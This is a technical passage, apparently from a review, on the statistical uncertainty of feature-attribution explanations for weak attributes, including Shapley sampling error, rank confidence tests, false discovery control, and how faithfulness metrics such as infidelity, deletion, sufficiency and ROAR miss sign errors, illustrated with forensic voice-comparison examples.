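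Estimation error is most likely to change the order of attributes whose contributions are nearly equal, and weak attributes often have nearly equal contributions. Suppose two attributes contribute 0.05 and 0.04, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.02. A run will rank them in the wrong order 36% of the time. With the same standard errors, a run would almost never reverse contributions of 2.30 and 1.61.

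Many developers measure an attribute's overall importance by averaging its absolute contributions over a set of inputs, which makes noise look like importance. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.04, an attribute that contributes nothing to any input gets an average of about 0.03.

More sampling helps, but slowly. To separate features *i* and *j* at error rate α, Goldwasser and Hooker estimate the number of samples per feature as

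$$n=\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2)$$

The hats mark estimated Shapley values, σ is the standard deviation of a feature's sampled changes, and *z* is 1.96 for an error rate of 5%. With standard deviations of 0.4, contributions 0.1 apart need about 120 samples each, and contributions 0.01 apart need about 12,000 each.

A program may stop long before that. *SIM-Shapley* (2025) stops sampling once the largest standard error is a small enough fraction of the span of all the estimates. If contributions ran from −2 to 3 and the user allowed an error of 1% of that span, sampling could end with a standard error of 0.05. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) proposes never drawing the same combination twice, so that the error vanishes once the program has tried them all. Trying them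 all is feasible for ten attributes, which have 1,024 combinations, but not for 205.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that repeated runs still give different explanations when they use improved estimators, even for predictions the model makes with high confidence. Some methods also train a second model to approximate the output when features are missing. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) proves that if this approximation is wrong by at most ε, each Shapley value can be wrong by up to 2ε, in addition to the sampling error. If ε is 0.05, a contribution estimated at 0.04 could really be −0.06, and more sampling would not reduce this error.

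### Which ranks can be trusted

Goldwasser and Hooker test whether the feature with the highest estimated importance is more important than each of the others, correcting for their use of the same data to select it. If the test confirms this, they test the second feature against those below it, and continue until a test fails. They tried this on neural networks for five standard datasets, with 30 inputs from each dataset and 50 runs per input. The share of runs with a wrongly confirmed rank never exceeded the chosen limit.

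The test confirmed few feature ranks on German Credit, a dataset with 20 features. At an error rate of 5%, for more than a quarter of the inputs, it could not confirm even the top feature. The median input had one confirmed rank, or two at an error rate of 20%, and the best case had six.

To confirm more ranks, Goldwasser and Hooker designed StableSHAP, which takes extra samples only where the order near the top is in doubt. For one input about income, marital status ranked first so clearly that the initial 100 samples were enough. By design, StableSHAP takes no extra samples for features well below the top group, so weak features remain poorly measured. A second algorithm, SPRT-SHAP, checks the order repeatedly as samples accumulate. At an error rate of 10%, it did not confirm an ordered top five on any of the five datasets. A related procedure for LIME confirmed one on three.

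These guarantees apply to one fixed model and one input. They mean that further sampling would probably not change the top ranks, but the model's parameters could still be wrong.

The choice of inputs to average over is another source of error in a ranking of average importance. In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2023) computed Shapley values exactly, to remove the sampling error in estimating them, then drew 1,000 samples of 50 inputs each from data on bicycle hire. One order of the features appeared in 69.4% of samples, and another, which placed the month and the working-day indicator differently, appeared in 29.1%.

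Neuhof and Benjamini give each feature a range of importance ranks. They compare every pair of features with a statistical test, tighten the threshold to allow for the number of tests, and count how many features are clearly above or below each one. In simulations, the ranges covered all the true ranks almost 100% of the time, although the target was 90%, so they are wider than necessary. The method can fail when importance values have extremely long tails.

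It sensibly gives all unused features the same range of ranks. In a dataset with 118 features, 31 had an importance of exactly zero, and each received the range 1 to 31, counting from the bottom. An ordinary ranking would have put them in an arbitrary order.

### Testing whether a contribution is zero

A significance test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a claim that there is no effect. For an attribute's contribution, this can be the claim that the attribute is unrelated to the true class or the claim that it has no effect on the model's score, and testing one does not test the other.

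The *conditional randomisation test*, from *Panning for Gold* (2016), concerns the world. Its null hypothesis is that the true class *Y* is independent of attribute *j* once all the other attributes are known:

$$Y \perp X_j \mid X_{-j}$$

The analyst computes some measure of the attribute's importance, replaces the attribute's values with random draws from its distribution given the other attributes, and computes the measure again. After many replacements, the *p-value* is roughly the share of replacements that scored at least as high as the real attribute. The method assumes the distribution of the attributes is known, so for 205 voice attributes the analyst would first have to estimate it.

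An attribute that exactly duplicates another satisfies this null hypothesis, even if it separates speakers well on its own, and a suppressor variable violates it. Neither result shows whether a particular classifier uses the attribute.

Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, test a fixed model on a single input instead. They take a set *S* of features as known and draw the rest from their distribution given *S*. The null hypothesis is that adding feature *j* to the known set leaves the distribution of the model's output unchanged:

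$$f(\tilde X_{S\cup\{j\}})\;\overset{d}{=}\;f(\tilde X_S)$$

The tildes mark inputs with some features filled in at random. As with observational Shapley values, a feature that the model never uses can still show an effect. A rejection shows that the model depends on *j* itself only when *S* contains all the other features.

Teneggi and colleagues connect the test to the effects that a Shapley value averages. For a model whose output lies between 0 and 1, if the average effect on a given set is γ, the expected p-value is at most about 1 − γ. At the 5% level, an effect above 0.95 is therefore significant, but an effect between −0.22 and 0.95, the range that contains every weak attribute, is uninformative by itself.

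A test based on Shapley values can miss strong contributions as well as weak ones. In one experiment, a network was used to detect malaria-infected cells in images divided into quarters. When two quarters contained infected cells, each received a Shapley value of about 0.5. Half of the individual tests for one of these quarters rejected their null hypotheses, but its Shapley value was too small to reject the overall hypothesis that the quarter never mattered, even though that hypothesis was false.

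Running the test directly can have the opposite problem, because any positive average effect becomes significant if the analyst averages over enough random fill-ins. With 99 comparison draws, the p-value approaches 0.01 whether the effect is 0.5 or 0.0001. Significance then reflects the computing budget and doesn't measure the size of the effect.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, test whether a fixed model's predictions, rather than the true classes, depend on named concepts, such as "stripes" in a picture of an animal. They use three null hypotheses. The first is that the prediction is independent of the concept over a population of inputs. The second, which is stricter, is that the prediction is independent of the concept given all the other concepts. The third is that, for a single input, learning the concept's observed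 value does not change the distribution of the prediction, given a chosen set of other concepts.

The test works like a series of bets. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes part of it against the null hypothesis before each observation. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets gain nothing on average. The tester rejects it if wealth ever reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level. The chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis is at most α. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) explains that this wealth, or betting score, is a likelihood ratio, so a wealth of 20 resembles a ratio of 20 in a voice comparison.

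Weak dependence takes longer to detect, so Teneggi and Sulam rank attributes by how long detection takes. They tried this on ten animal classes with eight models that link images to text. For each class, they tested ten attributes that the animal usually has and ten that it lacks. On average, 65% of the ten attributes ranked highest by the population test were ones the animal has, compared with 57% for the stricter test and 53% for a simpler linear method. Picking ten at random would give 50%. This percentage is an imperfect measure because a missing attribute can matter too. For example, the absence of stripes helps distinguish a lion from a tiger.

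A failure to reject may only mean that the test had too little data or was designed to detect a different pattern. Teneggi and Sulam also trained a network to count coloured digits in images whose dependencies they had set themselves. With 100 observations, the stricter test ranked an irrelevant digit above a relevant one. One version of that test could detect only certain kinds of difference and almost never rejected the null hypothesis, however much data it had.

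Detecting the contribution of a weak attribute such as C can take a lot of data. The null hypothesis is that two recordings of one speaker agree on C no more often than recordings of different speakers. An ideal tester who already knew C's likelihood ratios could multiply their wealth by the ratio for each same-speaker pair's result. Reaching the rejection threshold of 20 would take about 3,700 pairs, each from a different speaker, compared with about 53 for attribute B, which is as common as C but better detected. The Dutch forensic database has 302 speakers, so with one pair from each, the test would usually fail to reject the null hypothesis even though C does provide evidence.

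An interval around an attribute's estimated contribution distinguishes "no contribution" from "not enough data". An interval of −0.003 to 0.005 around an estimate of 0.001 rules out any contribution worth reporting. An interval of −0.05 to 0.07 around an estimate of 0.01 also includes zero, but it does not rule out a contribution of 0.05.

### Testing hundreds of attributes

If none of 205 attributes had any effect, testing each at the 5% level would still produce about ten false positives. The usual correction, Bonferroni's, divides the level by the number of tests, giving 0.00024. A randomisation test then needs at least 4,099 replacement draws per attribute to reach a p-value that low.

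Another option is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the attributes declared real. Without correction, this share can be high when the real effects are weak. Suppose 55 of the 205 attributes have an effect and the test detects each of these 20% of the time. On average, it will find 11 of them along with 7.5 false positives, so about two fifths of the discoveries will be false.

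Teneggi and Sulam control this rate by raising the wealth an attribute must reach. With 205 tests at the 5% level, a single discovery requires a wealth of 4,100, but if 100 attributes qualify together, each needs only 41. If attribute C were the only discovery, it would take about 10,000 pairs to reach 4,100.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) tests features inside neural networks by comparing them with *knockoffs*, which are artificial copies of the features. It reports 129 discoveries at a false discovery rate of 10% and takes this to mean that at most 10% of the 129 are false. This is too strong, because the rate is an average over repeated experiments and any single list can contain a higher proportion of false discoveries. *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (2025) calls controlling the false discovery rate only a minimal requirement, and a method that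 never selected anything would meet it.

Showing only statistically significant contributions also exaggerates them. If a true contribution of 0.04 has a standard error of 0.03, a positive estimate is significant at the 5% level only above 0.059, so every positive estimate that passes is at least 47% too high. An explanation that showed only significant attributes would omit most of the weak ones and overstate the rest.

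### What to report

Showing an interval beside each entry is the most direct way to tell a small contribution from none, provided the interval is labelled with the kind of error it covers. A sampling interval can be very narrow even if the parameters come from 50 speakers.

Showing attributes in tied groups is more honest than ranking them in an order that would change on the next run. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) uses repeated runs to find which pairs of features are distinguishable and which groups clearly stand out, and reports consistent results from few runs. But ties do not always form separate groups. For example, a contribution of 0.05 may be indistinguishable from both 0.03 and 0.07, even though 0.03 and 0.07 are clearly different. Giving each attribute a range of ranks, as Neuhof and Benjamini do, avoids having to draw a boundary between groups.

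A court or a rejected applicant usually has little use for 150 tiny entries with intervals. A pooled figure for all the weak attributes is easier to read and often more precise. For example, in a trial with forty independent attributes like C, 12 are present in both recordings, 14 are absent from both and 14 are present in only one. Their contributions add up to +0.46. If each estimated gap has a standard error of 0.05 and the errors are independent, the 95% range for the sum is about 0.2 to 0.7. Each entry alone is uncertain by a factor of several, but the errors partly cancel in the sum.

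Errors cancel much less when the attributes share them. If every gap were wrong by the same amount, for instance because of one unusual set of recordings, the range would widen to between 0.12 and 0.93. Pooling also hides conflict among the weak attributes, so the explanation could include both totals, +1.03 for the same speaker and −0.58 against. The developer should decide which attributes to pool before seeing the trial, so that an analyst can't move inconvenient evidence into the pool.

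## How faithfulness is measured, and what the measures miss at the weak end

An interval shows how precisely a developer has estimated a contribution, but not whether the contribution matches what the model does. To check that, researchers usually change the input, run the model again and compare the new score with the explanation. An online catalogue by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists several of these tests among the most influential measures of explanations.

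In the formulas below, *s*(*x*) is the model's score for the output under explanation, and φ*ⱼ* is the contribution that the explanation gives to attribute *j*. The input with the attributes in a set *S* removed is $x^{\setminus S}$, and the input with only those attributes kept is $x^{S}$. The effect of removing attribute *j* alone is

$$e_j=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus\{j\}})$$

This effect is positive if the attribute supported the output.

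In an invented example, an additive score of 3 comes from four attributes whose removal effects are 2, 1, 0.05 and −0.05. An explanation gives them contributions of 2, 1, −0.05 and 0.05. It is right about the strong attributes but gives both weak ones the wrong sign, so it presents evidence for the output as evidence against it, and vice versa.

### Comparing contributions with score changes

The simplest test removes each attribute in turn and calculates the correlation between the contributions and the effects. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses it under the name Faithfulness Estimate and credits it to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. The result lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better. With bars for averages, the example gives

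$$r=\frac{\sum_j(\phi_j-\bar\phi)(e_j-\bar e)}{\sqrt{\sum_j(\phi_j-\bar\phi)^2\,\sum_j(e_j-\bar e)^2}}=\frac{2.745}{2.755}=0.996$$

The two sign errors barely lower the correlation because the gap between the strong and weak attributes dominates both sums. Adding more weak attributes doesn't necessarily make the correlation more sensitive to such errors. Suppose a score has six strong attributes, three at +2 and three at −2, and 200 weak ones, half at +0.04 and half at −0.04. If an explanation reverses only the signs of the weak attributes, 97% of its signs are wrong, but the correlation is still 0.97.

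A variant called *faithfulness correlation* removes random sets of a fixed size and compares each drop in the score with the sum of the removed contributions. Shanklin and colleagues write it as

$$\operatorname{Corr}_S\Bigl(s(x)-s(x^{\setminus S}),\;\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Bigr)$$

Removing the four attributes in pairs gives 0.996 again.

Correlation is also unaffected by any error that is the same for every attribute. In the earlier trial, two strong attributes contributed 2.30 and −2.20, and forty weak ones contributed −0.05 each. An explanation that assigns zero to all forty weak attributes still has a correlation of 0.9998 with the actual contributions, although those forty together lower the score by 2 and reverse the decision.

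*Infidelity* measures the size of the errors directly. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as the average squared difference between the change in output that an explanation predicts and the change that occurs:

$$\text{INFD}=\operatorname{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi-[\,s(x)-s(x-I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here *I* is a random change to the input. If every attribute has the value 1 and removal sets it to 0, $I^{\top}\phi$ is the sum of the removed contributions. For single removals in the four-attribute example, the errors are 0, 0, −0.1 and 0.1, so the infidelity is 0.02/4 = 0.005. An explanation that assigned zero to every attribute would have an infidelity of 1.25.

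Infidelity penalizes an error of 0.1 equally whatever the size of the attribute's contribution. That error is 5% of a contribution of 2, but it can reverse the sign of a contribution of 0.05. An explanation that got every sign right but gave the first attribute 2.14 instead of 2 would also have an infidelity of about 0.005.

Which explanation scores best depends on the changes used in the test. Yeh and colleagues prove that the effects of single removals score best when the test removes one feature at a time, and that Shapley values score best when it removes sets of features drawn from a particular distribution. In the earlier score with an interaction, single removals had effects of 3 and 1.1, while the Shapley values were 2.5 and 0.6. If the test removes one attribute at a time, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.25. If it removes both together, the Shapley values add up to the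 exact change in the score, while the single-removal effects overstate it by 1.

Removing all the attributes at once tests only completeness, so the explanation with two wrong signs still passes. Sarpong and Commey point out that any method that guarantees completeness passes trivially.

### Removing attributes in order of importance

Other tests use the contributions only to rank the attributes. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two such tests for image classifiers, *deletion* and *insertion*. Deletion removes pixels from the image, most important first, and tracks the probability of the predicted class. A steep fall suggests the explanation found the pixels that matter, so a small area under the probability curve is good. Insertion starts with a heavily blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a large area is good.

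If $x_k$ is the input after *k* of *n* steps, the area under either curve is

$$\text{Area}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{s(x_{k-1})+s(x_k)}{2}$$

As the four attributes are deleted in the explanation's order, the classifier's score goes from 3 to 1, 0, 0.05 and 0, and the area under the curve is 0.6375. With the correct order, the fourth value would be −0.05 and the area 0.6125. Insertion gives an area of 2.3625, compared with 2.3875 for the correct order. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area. The difference is 1.725 for this explanation, and the best possible is 1.775.

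*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) instead removes image patches twice, once with the most important first and once with the least important first, and subtracts the first area from the second. Removing the least important first produces the same inputs as restoring the most important first, but in reverse order, so the two approaches give the same result if they replace removed features in the same way. In the paper's ImageNet test, the method with the best area when the least important patches were removed first was second best when the most important were removed first (0.165, compared with 0.161 for the best). A method can therefore be slightly worse at ranking the most important patches and still have the best overall score.

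Weak attributes come last in these rankings only if the tester ignores the signs of the contributions. If the ranking runs from the most positive contribution to the most negative, weak attributes are in the middle and strong evidence against the output comes last. A tester who removes the bottom of such a list as "unimportant" could be removing the most important counter-evidence.

DeYoung, Jain and others used a pair of tests for text classifiers that select some words as the reason for a decision. In *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), *comprehensiveness* is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the selected words are removed, and *sufficiency* is the drop when only those words remain:

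$$\text{COMP}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}),\qquad \text{SUFF}=s(x)-s(x^{R})$$

*R* is the set of selected words. An explanation scores as more faithful when its comprehensiveness is high and its sufficiency is low. If the explanation gives each attribute a contribution, *R* usually contains the *k* attributes with the highest contributions.

In the four-attribute example, keeping only the top two attributes leaves the score at 3, so sufficiency is 0, which suggests that the explanation omits nothing important. Removing the top two reduces the score to 0, so comprehensiveness is 3. Correcting the signs the explanation gives the weak attributes would change neither result, because the top two would stay the same.

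Averaging over several set sizes helps only partly. DeYoung and colleagues use the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. With 205 attributes, the largest set would contain about 102, and rearranging the explanation's other 103 contributions among themselves would change neither average.

An explanation can also score better on sufficiency by omitting evidence against the output. If three attributes contribute 2, 1 and −0.5, the full score is 2.5, but keeping only the top two raises it to 3. Sufficiency is then −0.5, which counts as better than the 0 from keeping all three.

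Both tests use probabilities, so they are also less sensitive to weak effects when the model is confident. Testing on the log-odds scale avoids this.

### Checking the attributes that supposedly don't matter

A few tests focus on the bottom of the ranking. *Non-sensitivity*, from *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020), compares the set $A_0$ of features with a contribution of exactly zero with the set $X_0$ of features that have no effect when they vary and the others stay fixed. It counts the features that belong to only one of the sets:

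$$|A_0\,\triangle\,X_0|$$

The explanation with two wrong signs gets the best result, 0, because all four attributes have an effect and none has a contribution of zero. Replacing both wrong contributions with zero would worsen the result to 2, although it would reduce infidelity from 0.005 to 0.00125.

Small numerical errors also affect the non-sensitivity count. If sampling gives an unused attribute a contribution of 0.0001, the count rises by 1, just as it would for a contribution of 2. A tester can treat values below some tolerance as zero, but a tolerance of 0.05 would remove most of the weak attributes along with the noise.

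Another of Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez's measures, *monotonicity*, is the rank correlation between the absolute values of the features' contributions and the average error caused by not knowing each feature. Taking absolute values removes the wrong signs, so the explanation gets a perfect 1 if that error is proportional to the size of the removal effect. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes another faithfulness measure that discards signs.

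The *prediction gap on unimportant features* (PGU) changes everything outside the top *k* at random and averages the absolute change in the score:

$$\text{PGU}_k=\operatorname{E}\bigl[\,|s(x)-s(x')|\,\bigr]$$

Here *x*′ is the input after the random change, and a small gap is good. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) uses a test of this kind, repeatedly adding noise to the unimportant features and averaging the results. The companion test, PGI, changes the important features instead, and a large gap is good. *Accurate estimation of feature importance faithfulness for tree models* (2024) notes that PGI depends only on the order of the features. PGU does too, so neither test can detect an attribution with the wrong size or sign if the order stays the same.

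Testing with random changes also underestimates weak effects that add up. Suppose forty features each change the score by 0.05 per unit, and the tester adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to all of them. The average absolute change in the score is 0.25, but moving all forty features up by one unit would change it by 2. If half of the features lowered the score instead, the average absolute change from noise would still be 0.25, but moving all forty up together would leave the score unchanged.

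*Effective complexity*, also from Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, is more useful here. It is the smallest number of top-ranked features that the tester must hold fixed to keep the average error below a chosen tolerance while the others vary. Suppose the error is the squared change in the score, the tolerance is 0.01, and each feature that isn't fixed has a 50% chance of being removed. The four-attribute example then has an effective complexity of 2, while the trial with forty weak attributes at −0.05 has an effective complexity of 39 out of 42, which shows that the small effects matter together. It still doesn't show whether their contributions have the right signs.

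The table compares the tests on the four-attribute example. For contrast, the last column shows an explanation that swaps the two strong contributions but gets the weak ones right. For PGU, each weak attribute has a 50% chance of being removed.

| Test | Correct contributions | Both weak signs wrong | Strong contributions swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with single effects | 1 | 0.996 | 0.637 |
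| Infidelity, single removals | 0 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Insertion area minus deletion area | 1.775 | 1.725 | 1.275 |
| Comprehensiveness, top two | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sufficiency, top two | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-sensitivity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PGU, outside the top two | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Correct signs among the weak pair | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

### Tests aimed at weak attributes

Errors among the weak attributes become obvious when the tester leaves out the strong ones. The correlation within the weak pair is −1. Two points almost always give 1 or −1, but the correlation is also −1 among the 200 weak attributes in the larger example, where the correlation across all attributes was 0.97.

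The correlation within the weak group will normally be lower than the overall correlation, even for a reasonable explanation. If the errors in the weak contributions are independent of the true effects and have the same variance as them, the correlation is about 0.71, so the contributions are noisy but still informative.

*Sign agreement* is the share of attributes whose contribution has the same sign as their removal effect. Guessing each sign independently would get half right on average, and with 200 weak attributes the share would fall between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time. A share of 70% would therefore be clear evidence that the signs carry information. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023) uses a sign match ratio to compare one explanation method with another. Two methods can share the same error, so a test of faithfulness has to compare the explanation with changes in the model's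 own score.

An explanation that made every weak contribution five times too large would pass both of these tests. To detect this, the tester can divide the squared errors in the weak group *W* by the squared effects:

$$\frac{\sum_{j\in W}(\phi_j-e_j)^2}{\sum_{j\in W}e_j^2}$$

The ratio is 0 if the contributions are correct and 1 if they are all set to zero. The explanation gives the two weak attributes the wrong signs, so their ratio is 0.02/0.005 = 4, which is worse than leaving them out. Over all four attributes, the ratio is 0.004.

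These tests require removing the weak attributes one at a time, which takes one extra model run per attribute. Single removals can miss the effect of attributes that stand in for each other. Suppose a model adds 0.5 to the score if at least one of five attributes is present, and an input has all five. Removing any one changes nothing, but removing all five lowers the score by 0.5. Shapley values of 0.1 each would look wrong when the attributes are removed one at a time and right when all five are removed together.

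The joint test removes the whole weak group and compares the change with the sum of its contributions:

$$s(x)-s(x^{\setminus W})\quad\text{against}\quad\sum_{j\in W}\phi_j$$

Removing all the weak attributes together is particularly good at detecting small effects in the same direction. In the trial with forty attributes at −0.05 each, this raises the score from −1.90 to +0.10. An explanation that gave each of them zero would predict no change, so its error is 2 points, compared with 0.05 when any one of them is removed. Top-two sufficiency would also detect this error, because keeping only the strong attributes is the same as removing all the weak ones.

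The joint test doesn't work when effects cancel. In the four-attribute example, removing both weak attributes changes the score by 0.05 − 0.05 = 0, and the wrong contributions also add up to 0, so the explanation gets a perfect result. With forty attributes, half at +0.05 and half at −0.05, an explanation that reversed every sign would also get a perfect result.

To avoid this, the tester can remove the attributes with positive contributions separately from those with negative ones. If an explanation reversed all forty signs, it would predict a fall of 1 point when the tester removed the twenty supposedly positive attributes, but the score would rise by 1 point. The tester can also remove random halves of the forty attributes. The score would then typically change by about 0.16 in the opposite direction to the prediction, a larger discrepancy than single removals produce. Random halves can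 also expose errors that cancel within the positive or negative attributes.

A control can show whether a test is sensitive enough. The *User guidelines* for Quantus, a software library of explanation tests, recommend including a random explanation for comparison. For weak attributes, the tester could shuffle only the weak contributions. If this hardly changes the test result, a good result is little evidence that the explanation is faithful for the weak attributes.

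### What it means to remove an attribute

All these tests depend on how the tester removes an attribute. DFKI's *Helper Functions*, a page in the same catalogue, notes that this choice can significantly affect a test's results and their interpretation. Setting a binary attribute to 0, the obvious method, means that the system didn't detect the attribute, which is itself evidence.

If the score is additive, the tester can instead drop the attribute's term, which treats the attribute as unknown. The table shows how much each method lowers the score for each of the three attributes from the two-state model when both recordings show the attribute.

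| Attribute | Drop its term | Set to 0 in both recordings | Set to 0 in one recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: rare, well detected | 2.52 | 2.50 | 3.28 |
| B: held by half, fairly well detected | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| C: held by half, poorly detected | 0.048 | 0.016 | 0.089 |

For A, setting both values to 0 is almost the same as dropping the term, because shared absence of a rare attribute is nearly neutral. For C, setting both values to 0 gives only a third of the right answer, because it replaces a shared presence worth 0.048 with a shared absence worth 0.033. Setting one value to 0 creates a mismatch and nearly doubles the effect. A test that removes attributes in either way would rate exactly correct contributions poorly.

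Setting values to 0 also can't test attributes that are already 0. The *Supplementary material for RISE* gives a deletion procedure that sets pixels to 0 until all of them are 0, which has no effect on pixels that are already black. Likewise, if neither recording shows attribute C, setting it to 0 changes nothing, although dropping its term would lower the score by 0.033. Most of BA-LR's rare attributes are absent from both recordings in most trials, so this method wouldn't test their contributions in those trials.

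If the tester drops terms instead, an additive explanation passes, by construction, every test that compares it with score changes. It can fail only if the code has a bug or the explanation uses outdated weights, such as those from before fusion.

### Inputs unlike any in training

Most other models have no separate term to drop, so the tester has to replace the attribute with something else, and the resulting input may be unlike anything in the training data. Petsiuk and colleagues note that if pixels are restored on a plain background and the restored region happens to be oval, the classifier may confidently label it a balloon. They therefore blurred the background for insertion. For deletion, they replaced pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

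Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, call the resulting distortion *missingness bias*. They show a network that finds a tumour in a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts of the image, although the tumour is still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class for altered and for clean inputs:

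$$\text{bias}=\sum_c p'_c\,\ln\frac{p'_c}{p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of clean inputs that the model puts in class *c*, and $p'_c$ is the share of altered inputs it puts there. If a voice system answered "same speaker" in 50% of clean trials and 20% of altered ones, the bias would be 0.19. The measure can miss distortions that cancel. If blanking attributes changed equal numbers of answers from "same" to "different" and from "different" to "same", the shares would not change and the bias would be 0.

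Even a small bias can reverse the apparent effect of a weak attribute. Suppose blanking any attribute lowers the score by 0.1 just because the altered input is unlike the training data. Effects of 2, 1, 0.05 and −0.05 would then appear as 2.1, 1.1, 0.15 and 0.05. The last one has the wrong sign, so a test would penalize an explanation that gave the correct sign. The correlation test would not reveal the problem, because adding 0.1 to every effect leaves the correlation unchanged.

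One remedy is to use more realistic replacements. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) fills in the removed pixels by *inpainting*, which uses a second model to generate plausible content, and discards changes that lead to unrelated classes. But realistic replacements can put back the evidence the tester meant to remove. If two voice attributes always occur together and the classifier uses only one, a program that fills in the missing value from the other will restore it exactly, and the attribute the classifier uses will appear to have no effect.

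*Remove-and-retrain* (ROAR), which Sara Hooker and others introduced in 2019, makes the altered inputs familiar to the model. The tester removes the top-ranked share *t* of features from every training and test input, trains a new model on the result, and compares its accuracy with the original's:

$$\text{drop}_t=\text{accuracy}(f)-\text{accuracy}(f_t)$$

Here *f* is the original model and $f_t$ is the retrained one. A large drop suggests that the explanation found informative features. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, reports that Hooker and others found several explanation methods did little better than random rankings.

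ROAR tests whether the data still contain enough information after the removal, not whether the original model used the removed features. If the original model relies on one of two identical attributes and that one is removed, the retrained model can use the other and lose no accuracy. The test also has little power for weak attributes. In a system with a hundred independent attributes like B and forty like C, retraining without the forty would raise the equal error rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, which ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide. Accuracy also doesn't show whether each attribute raised or lowered the score, so the wrong signs in the four-attribute example would matter only if they changed which attributes the tester removed.

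*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) adds that ROAR can leak information. An explanation may select different features for different classes, so the pattern of gaps can reveal the class to the new model, much as the positions of selected words did in Jacovi and Goldberg's film-review experiment. A later method, ROAD, reduces this leakage by filling each gap with a noisy estimate from neighbouring pixels, and doesn't require retraining. According to the paper, though, ROAD doesn't fully remove the pixels.

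Developers can also build a model that accepts missing features. Sridhar and colleagues describe image networks with a special marker for missing patches, and others that suppress the influence of the removed region. These designs come closest to dropping a term from a sum, but an auditor who has to test a finished model cannot use them.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a cheaper correction, *MCal*, which leaves the model as it is and adjusts only its outputs. If *z* is the list of class scores for an altered input, the corrected list is

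$$R(z)=Wz+b$$

MCal fits *W* and *b*, only six numbers when there are two classes, so that the corrected predictions for altered inputs match the model's original predictions for the clean ones. Because the bias depends on how much of the input is missing, the MCal paper recommends a separate correction for each level of removal. In tests on medical images, text and tables, MCal consistently reduced the bias and often did as well as retraining or better. On brain scans, LIME and SHAP explanations of the corrected model also had better sufficiency.

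MCal's fitting procedure counts every changed prediction as an error, but some predictions should change when the tester removes real evidence, so MCal may correct too much. The correction also has to be very accurate for weak attributes. If removal itself lowers the score by 0.1 and the correction adds back only 0.04, a drop of 0.06 remains, and an attribute whose true effect is −0.05 still appears to have an effect of +0.01.

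## How far the faithfulness tests can be trusted

Two faithfulness tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, even when the tester knows all of the model's scores exactly. Shanklin and colleagues prove this for infidelity, which compares contributions with score changes, and for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which respectively keep and remove the top-ranked features.

### Tests that reverse each other's rankings

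The model in the proof has four binary features. The input has all four and scores 20. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Features 1 and 2 together score 1, features 2 and 3 score 7, features 3 and 4 score 6, and features 1 and 4 score 5. Any single feature alone scores 0.

| Contributions given | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
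|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation does best on each test. The first explanation correctly predicts the change in score when any single feature is removed, so its infidelity is 0, but it has the worst sufficiency because its top two features alone give a score of only 1. The third has the best comprehensiveness because removing features 3 and 4 leaves a score of only 1.

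Interactions cause the conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Feature 1 adds 12 points to the score when the other three features are present, but only 1 point when feature 2 is the only other feature present. In an additive score, if removing an attribute means dropping its term, the removed and retained terms add up to the same total whichever attributes are removed. The two tests therefore rank any two explanations that select the same number of attributes in the same order.

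Infidelity can disagree with sufficiency and comprehensiveness even when the score is additive, and weak attributes are enough to cause this. Suppose the true terms are 2, 0.05 and 0.04. One explanation gives 2, 0.04 and 0.05, and another gives 4, 0.05 and 0.04. The first scores far better on infidelity, at 0.00007 against 1.33. The second scores better on sufficiency and comprehensiveness for the top two attributes, by only 0.01, because it ranks the two weak attributes correctly.

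### Which choices make weak attributes count

Shanklin and colleagues break a test down into three choices. The tester decides which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the judgements into one number. In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation *e* is

$$\text{Faith}(e)=\mathcal A_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega)\bigr]$$

where ν is the distribution of comparisons ω, ℓ is the rule for judging each one, and $\mathcal A$ is the rule for combining them, usually an average or a correlation.

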